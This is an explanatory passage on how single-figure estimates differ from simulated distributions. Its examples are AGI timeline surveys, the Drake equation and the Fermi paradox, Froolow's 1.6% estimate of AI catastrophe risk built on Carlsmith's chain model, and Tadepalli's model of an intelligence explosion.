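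A forecast can also be conditional on the event happening at all. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts about AI, reported a median date of 2050 for AGI, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive by then was 80%. If one person held both views, 2050 would be the 40th percentile of their full forecast, without the condition (50% × 0.8), and their unconditional median would be later.

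In 2021, Lifland gave transformative AI slightly more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His median was 2060. Among the outcomes in which it arrived by 2100, 2060 was the 75th percentile, because 50% is three quarters of two thirds. The median of those outcomes was the year when his overall probability reached 33%, which linear interpolation puts at about 2050. He could have quoted either 2050 or 2060 as his median without changing his forecast.

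The calculation is less secure for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because 2050 and 80% are medians of answers to two separate questions. The person in the middle for one question need not be in the middle for the other. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panel member | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
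| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but the median member's own probability is only 27%. The gap is large because Member C doubts that AGI will arrive but is confident that it would come early if it did. On a real panel, people who are more confident that AGI will arrive may also tend to expect it sooner. If the members ranked in the same order on both questions, the product of the medians would equal the median of the products, and 2050 would be exactly at the 40th percentile. The institute could calculate the median of the products directly by multiplying each member's two probabilities before taking the median.

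## Yes-or-no questions answered by simulation

A deterministic run of a timelines model gives a single yes or no to whether AGI will arrive by 2050, and the answer is "yes" whether the run's date is 2030 or 2049. A simulation gives the share of draws in which the answer is yes. If the deterministic run is at the 50th percentile, its answer matches that of at least half the draws. If the run is at some other percentile, or if the answer depends on several conditions at once, its answer can differ from that of most draws.

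### The Drake equation

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that humans could detect, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

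Many published estimates of N are large, yet astronomers have found no other civilisation. This conflict is known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it arises because people enter a single value for each factor and treat the result as certain.

They illustrate this with an invented model in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With every factor at its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it had none would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they draw the nine factors at random instead, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies have no civilisations.

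The figure of 100 is correct as an average, because the means of independent inputs multiply. But it is at about the 82nd percentile of the simulated values of N, whose median is about 9 (calculated from the nine distributions). The mistake is to calculate the chance of an empty galaxy, e⁻ᴺ, only once, at the average N. That chance falls so steeply as N rises that almost all of the 21.45% comes from draws with a low N, which the single calculation leaves out.

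Sandberg and colleagues then simulate the Drake equation itself in two ways. In one, each draw picks a published estimate at random for every factor. The resulting N has a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but it is below 1 in 30% of draws. They treat N below 1 as meaning that humanity is alone in the galaxy, which changes the probability by only about one percentage point. In the other simulation, they use their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is, and 52% of draws are below 1. Here are three single figures for N from that second simulation:

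| How the figure is obtained | N | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| Every factor at its mean | 27 million | 97th |
| Every factor at its median | 2,000 | 73rd |
| Median of the simulated draws | 0.32 | 50th |

The paper reports a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32 for the draws. The 2,000 and the ranks are calculated from its distributions. Both deterministic runs predict a galaxy with many civilisations, while just over half of the draws predict none.

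The median-parameter run gives too high a result because of the fraction of planets that develop life. The other six factors are log-uniform, so their errors balance on a log scale. For life, the rate in the paper is lognormal, with a median of one origin of life per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. At the median rate, 63% of planets develop life. A rate a billion times lower reduces that fraction to about one in a billion, while a rate a billion times higher can raise it only to 100%.

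Fifty orders of magnitude is a very large uncertainty. The paper's justification is that little is known about the chemistry that started life, including how much suitable material a planet has and how often the right reaction happens. A much narrower distribution would still leave a substantial chance that we are alone, though most draws would no longer fall below 1. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, about 31% of draws would be below 1, and with no uncertainty about the rate at all, about 12% would be.

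These shares describe what someone should have expected before looking for other civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues then give less weight to draws in which astronomers would probably have found something. Taking account of a survey of 1,000 nearby stars raises the 52% only slightly, but the absence of any settlement of the galaxy raises it to 99.6%.

### The 1.6% estimate of AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, applies the same method to the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Froolow entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that estimated the risk at 15%.

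The essay adapts a 2021 model by Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires every step in a chain to happen. Multiplying the probability of each step, given the steps before it, gives the overall risk. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, and assumed that advanced AI is invented:

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
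| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI encounters situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| It gains enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The product of these averages is 18.7%. Froolow then ran 5,000 draws, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. About 51% of the draws gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Interpolating on a log scale puts 18.7% at about the 80th percentile.

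Most of the draws are lower than the product of the averages because a probability can't exceed 100%. If one of the six probabilities in a chain is 10%, the product can't be above 10%, however high the other five are.

The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of these draws, not their mean or median. Calculating it involves converting each risk p into odds, p/(1 − p), averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back into a probability. The median is just under 3%. The geometric mean of odds is lower because some draws are thousands of times smaller than the median, and averaging logarithms gives those draws a lot of influence.

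### Uncertainty about the probability of a single event

The main reply to the essay is that when the probability of a single event is uncertain, the overall probability of the event is the mean of that uncertain probability. Suppose a patient has taken one of two drugs, and her doctor doesn't know which. One drug causes a bad reaction in 1% of patients and the other in 33%. If each drug is equally likely, her chance of a reaction is 17%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability gives 6.6%, but an insurer who charged 6.6 cents for each dollar of cover would lose about 10 cents per dollar of cover on average.

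The essay's own figures show that 1.6% is too low as an overall probability. If 5% of draws have a risk of at least 50%, those draws alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The mean of all the draws is about 9.65%.

This is also the figure that corresponds to Sandberg and colleagues' 21.45%, which is the chance that the galaxy is empty, averaged over draws. They had to convert the Drake equation's output, a number of civilisations, into a probability before averaging, whereas Carlsmith's chain already outputs a probability that only needs to be averaged.

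Froolow's defence was that the geometric mean of odds is a good way to pool forecasts from different people. There is some support for this when each forecaster has considered all the evidence. But a draw in this simulation isn't anybody's forecast, because its six answers usually come from six different people. The result depends heavily on how the same survey answers are combined:

| Method | Risk |
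|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds of the mixed draws | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds of each respondent's own product | 2.3% |
| Median of the mixed draws | Just under 3% |
| Mean of the mixed draws | 9.65% |
| Mean of each respondent's own product | 17.3% |
| Product of the six average answers | 18.7% |
| Average answer when asked directly for the overall risk | 23.2% |

The averages in the last two rows are also geometric means of odds, taken separately for each question. For the six steps, these are higher overall than the ordinary means, whose product is 9.74%. The simulation draws each step independently, so its mean had to be close to 9.74%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing how the answers are averaged, so the essay's description of it as an effect of uncertainty is misleading.

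Mixing answers from different respondents can also lower the mean. Suppose one person gives 20% for every step and another gives 95%. Multiplying each person's own answers together gives 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. Picking one of their two answers at random for each step gives a mean of 3.6%, because most draws contain several of the low answers. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raises the mean from 9.65% to 17.3%. Some respondents skipped questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others.

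The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question.

The spread of the draws can still matter for decisions. In the two-drug example, a test that showed which drug the patient had taken would be worth paying for. Froolow's recommendation to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure. However, the survey can't show how much there is to find out. A respondent who says 50% may think that a step is as unpredictable as a coin toss, or that it is either almost certain or almost impossible and research could settle which. The simulation doesn't distinguish between these two views.

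### Uncertainty about the structure of the model

Other objections concern the chain itself. A model in which catastrophe requires six things to happen turns wide uncertainty into many low-risk draws, while one in which safety requires six things to happen turns it into many high-risk draws. If the survey answers were instead probabilities for six conditions that all had to hold for humanity to be safe, 51% of draws would have a risk above 97%, and the mean risk would be about 90%. This mirror image of Carlsmith's model is only meant to show the effect of structure, but giving it a weight of 10% would raise the overall mean from 9.65% to about 18%.

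The essay acknowledges a related problem, which is that its model includes only one advanced AI. If developers build 20 such systems, and each independently has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 46%. A draw that counts as low-risk for one system may therefore not be low-risk for all 20 together.

Froolow tested the structure by merging some of the steps, leaving four. Very low risks became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. This addresses the concern that the chain has too many steps, but not the objection that there may be other routes to catastrophe, because catastrophe in the shorter model still requires every step to happen.

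### Two conditions for an intelligence explosion

A model can also output a yes-or-no answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of computers and human researchers solely because AI systems improve the software behind their successors.

In his model, this requires AI to improve in both capability, the share of AI research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, how much research it produces from a given amount of computing on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do limit the pace of research. AI that improves only in capability has to spread the same computing across more and more tasks.

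He measures each front by its returns. The efficiency returns are the number of times that efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and the capability returns are similar. Progress accelerates only if both are above 1, so the smaller of the two decides the outcome. With his baseline inputs they are 1.07 and 3.45, and the deterministic answer is yes. He then ran 200,000 draws:

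| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

A lognormal fitted to the efficiency interval has a median of 1.06 and 56% of its probability above 1, matching the simulation. If the two returns were independent, both would be above 1 in 56% × 85%, or about 48%, of draws. The simulated share is slightly higher because both returns have the same denominator, the growth rate of research staff, so a draw with slow staff growth raises both.

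The deterministic run has an efficiency return at the 50th percentile, but its capability return of 3.45 is at about the 77th (calculated from the input distributions). It is also well above 2.2, the geometric midpoint of its 95% interval. The formula for the capability returns shows why:

capability returns = k × s × g_h ÷ ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, s is the share of that growth due to better software, and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. The index k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At its baseline value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. The last input, σ, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

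The baseline values of g_h and g_R are at the centres of their distributions, but the other three are not. The last column shows the capability returns, starting from 3.45, as the inputs are moved to their medians one at a time and kept there.

| Input | Baseline | Median of its distribution | Percentile of the baseline | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1.31 | 0.99 | 72nd | 2.60 |
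| σ | 0.61 | 0.415 | 73rd | 1.73 |
| s | 0.46 | 0.51 | 38th | 1.92 |

Running the model with its parameters at their true medians therefore gives 1.92, at about the 47th percentile. Nearly all of the gap between 3.45 and the simulated median comes from the choice of baseline values, and very little from how the model combines its inputs.

The ranges are lopsided because Tadepalli built them from different sources than the baselines. His baseline for k comes from METR tasks that take humans more than four hours. The bottom of the range, 0.52, comes from repeating the calculation with a one-hour threshold, and the top, 1.87, comes from a study of software developers. He takes the baseline for σ, 0.61, from an existing economic model because nobody has estimated σ directly. That model's range is 0.17 to 0.83, but he extends the lower end to zero because one study suggests that computing can't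 substitute for researchers at all. Most draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 0.83 therefore fall below the baseline.

This choice has a large effect on the capability returns but a small one on the yes-or-no answer. If the three distributions had medians equal to the baseline values and the same spread on a log scale, both returns would be above 1 in about 55% of draws instead of 49%. Efficiency would still determine the answer in most of the remaining draws.

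### How much depends on the efficiency estimate

Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

His baseline for this rate, 0.92 a year in logarithms (about 2.5 times a year), is a weighted average of four estimates. Using each source alone would give very different answers:

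| Source of the estimate | Weight | Rate | Share of draws with efficiency returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for running AI models | 1/2 | 1.17 | 74% |
| Computing needed to train language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 66% |
| Computer vision | 1/6 | 0.92 | 56% |
| Improvements that don't depend on a model's size | 1/6 | 0.09 | Almost 0% |

The shares are calculated from the published rates and intervals, assuming each rate is lognormally distributed. The paper gives no interval for the lowest estimate, so its interval is assumed to have the same relative width as the one for training language models.

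The simulation draws from a single lognormal around the average, much as Kumar and Manning did for the growth of computing. The lowest estimate is more than five standard deviations below the centre, so the simulation would almost never draw a value that low. Drawing from the four sources in proportion to their weights would hardly change the answer, with efficiency returns above 1 in about 57% of draws. The low estimate would then rule out an explosion in a sixth of draws and leave the others higher, instead of lowering the average for every draw as it does in the published version.

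The deterministic answer changes more easily than the share of draws. It would switch from yes to no if the efficiency returns fell by 7%. Counting computing for experiments as well as staff raises the growth of research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80.

Tadepalli cautions that 49% is a share of draws from his chosen distributions, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. As with Carlsmith's chain, the draws vary the model's inputs but not its structure. The model leaves out the need for experiments that use large amounts of computing, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. It also assumes that humans always do some research tasks, so it can't represent an explosion that begins once AI does all of them.
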